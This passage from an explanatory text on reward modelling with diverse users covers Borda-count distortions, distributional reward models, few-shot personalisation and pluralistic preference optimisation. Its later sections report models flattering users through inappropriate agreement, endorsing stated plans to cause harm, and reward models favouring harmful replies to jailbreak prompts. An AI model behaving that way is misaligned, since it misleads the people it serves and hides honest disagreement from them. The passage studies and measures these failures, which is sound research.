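Users also want different things, and a reward model gives each response the same score for all of them. Suppose response A is 1 point more useful than response B for 60% of users, and B is 5 points more useful than A for the other 40%. If everyone chooses the response that is more useful to them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. But B is 1.4 points more useful on average (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1).

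The labels would be the same whether the minority preferred B by 0.1 points or by 50. Training can magnify the majority's advantage. If the reference model writes each reply half the time and the KL penalty's weight is 0.1, the best policy writes A 98% of the time.

Labels contain some information about how strongly people prefer a response if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, with these differences in usefulness as score gaps. The majority then picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. Overall, A wins 44% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly favours B. But if the majority preferred A by 2 points instead of 1, A would win 53% of comparisons, and the reward model would favour A even though B would still be more useful on average, by 0.8 points.

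Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is a slight improvement for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money. They prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average usefulness from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

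It also proves that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule, if labellers compare every pair equally often. The Borda count here is the average win rate from Munos and colleagues' result, but the link to voting helps explain some odd consequences.

Suppose the developers add a third reply, C. The 60% group ranks the replies A, B, C, and the 40% group ranks them B, C, A.

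| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now has the highest Borda count, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. The fitted reward model scores B about 0.31 above A and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, has reversed the order of the other two.

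People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. Users could coordinate their votes in this way to influence a model.

Recording how strongly people feel would avoid some of these problems but create others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Users could also exaggerate how strongly they feel.

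### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted preference is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s means that people, or labelling instructions, disagree about the response. More data need not reduce it, because it describes disagreement and not a shortage of labels.

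Developers can then train the policy on a low point in the range of predicted scores instead of the mean. If one reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, 1% of its predicted scores fall below about −3.7. For a reply with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the corresponding value is about −0.7. Training on these values would favour the second reply despite its lower mean.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, which combines choices about helpfulness with choices about avoiding harm. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Another version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, reduced this to 13.4% when it rated responses by the low end of their predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%,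 compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. When the new models didn't use the low end, they did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one. The experiment tested conflicting labelling instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about users with conflicting tastes.

### Using a person's earlier choices

A model that can identify a user's group doesn't have to compromise between groups. In the first example, it could give A to the 60% who prefer it and B to everyone else. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to infer a user's tastes from a few earlier choices.

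Each training example contains several choices by one user, followed by a new prompt and two responses. Training applies a direct method's loss, usually that of identity preference optimisation, to the user's choice between those two responses. After training on many users, the policy can adapt to a new person from their choices in its prompt, without changing its parameters. In one version, it first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Eight choices can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user, so the policy also depends on patterns learned from other people.

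Singh and colleagues trained the policy on invented users, with language models writing the responses and making the choices. For general questions, they created 1,500 user descriptions and fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. These are its win rates against the original model, as judged by a language model from each user's point of view:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Identity preference optimisation | 72.4% |
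| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

Fifty real people then made some choices and compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate varied responses 72% of the time. Real users' choices can therefore help a model give them better answers. But the human study did not include ordinary identity preference optimisation, which achieved about two-thirds of FSPO's gain in the simulation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

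### The risk of flattering one person more

If someone regularly chooses replies that agree with them, a model that has learned their tastes may agree with them even more. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce users' biases and create echo chambers, and leave the problem to future work. Their main experiments avoided it by using questions about topics such as travel and hobbies, where agreeing with someone's tastes does little harm.

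Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related form of personalisation on 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a message designed to invite unwarranted agreement. A profile that matched the user in the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

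These results support the objection, but they come from profiles in the prompt, not from models fitted to a person's choices. A user who consistently chose frank answers might teach a personalised model to be less sycophantic. The risk is greater with users who don't want to hear disagreement. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to other views, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to them.

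OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o episode contain the same tension. In the shorter one, OpenAI proposes more personalisation as part of the solution, including a choice of default personalities. In the longer one, it reports that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

### Including people who never give feedback

Advice about a quarrel affects the other person in it, who never sees the response or gives feedback on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed pluralistic preference optimisation to represent such people when training models to give personal advice. For example, when a user asks whether to have an AI write their conference reviews, a frozen copy of the language model lists people this might affect and keeps the three most relevant, such as the papers' authors, the conference organiser who relies on the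 reviews, and the user's partner.

The policy then writes ten answers, some from these people's points of view. The frozen copy predicts whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each answer. If everyone accepts one answer and anyone vetoes another, the training program labels the first as preferred to the second. It then trains the policy with DPO's loss and an extra term that makes preferred answers more likely, and repeats the process with newly sampled answers.

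A veto can show that a user finds a reply unacceptable, which a simple comparison leaves out. In the example with A and B, the majority might be willing to accept either reply, while the minority vetoed A. The method would then rank B above A, even though A wins most comparisons.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report large reductions in sycophancy. Some of their tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

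| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Cleared a user whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Cleared both people when each told their side of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Distance from the human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The first and last measures count only answers that clearly endorse or criticise the user's action. On plans to cause harm, the original Qwen model took a clear position in 16% of its answers, while the trained version did so in 86%. The trained model also criticised more of the users whom the forum judged blameless. Its judgements about other people's interests came from a language model, which may have stereotyped those people.

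The study collected no new ratings from users. If people prefer being reassured to being challenged, a reward model trained on their clicks could push the policy back towards agreement in the next round.
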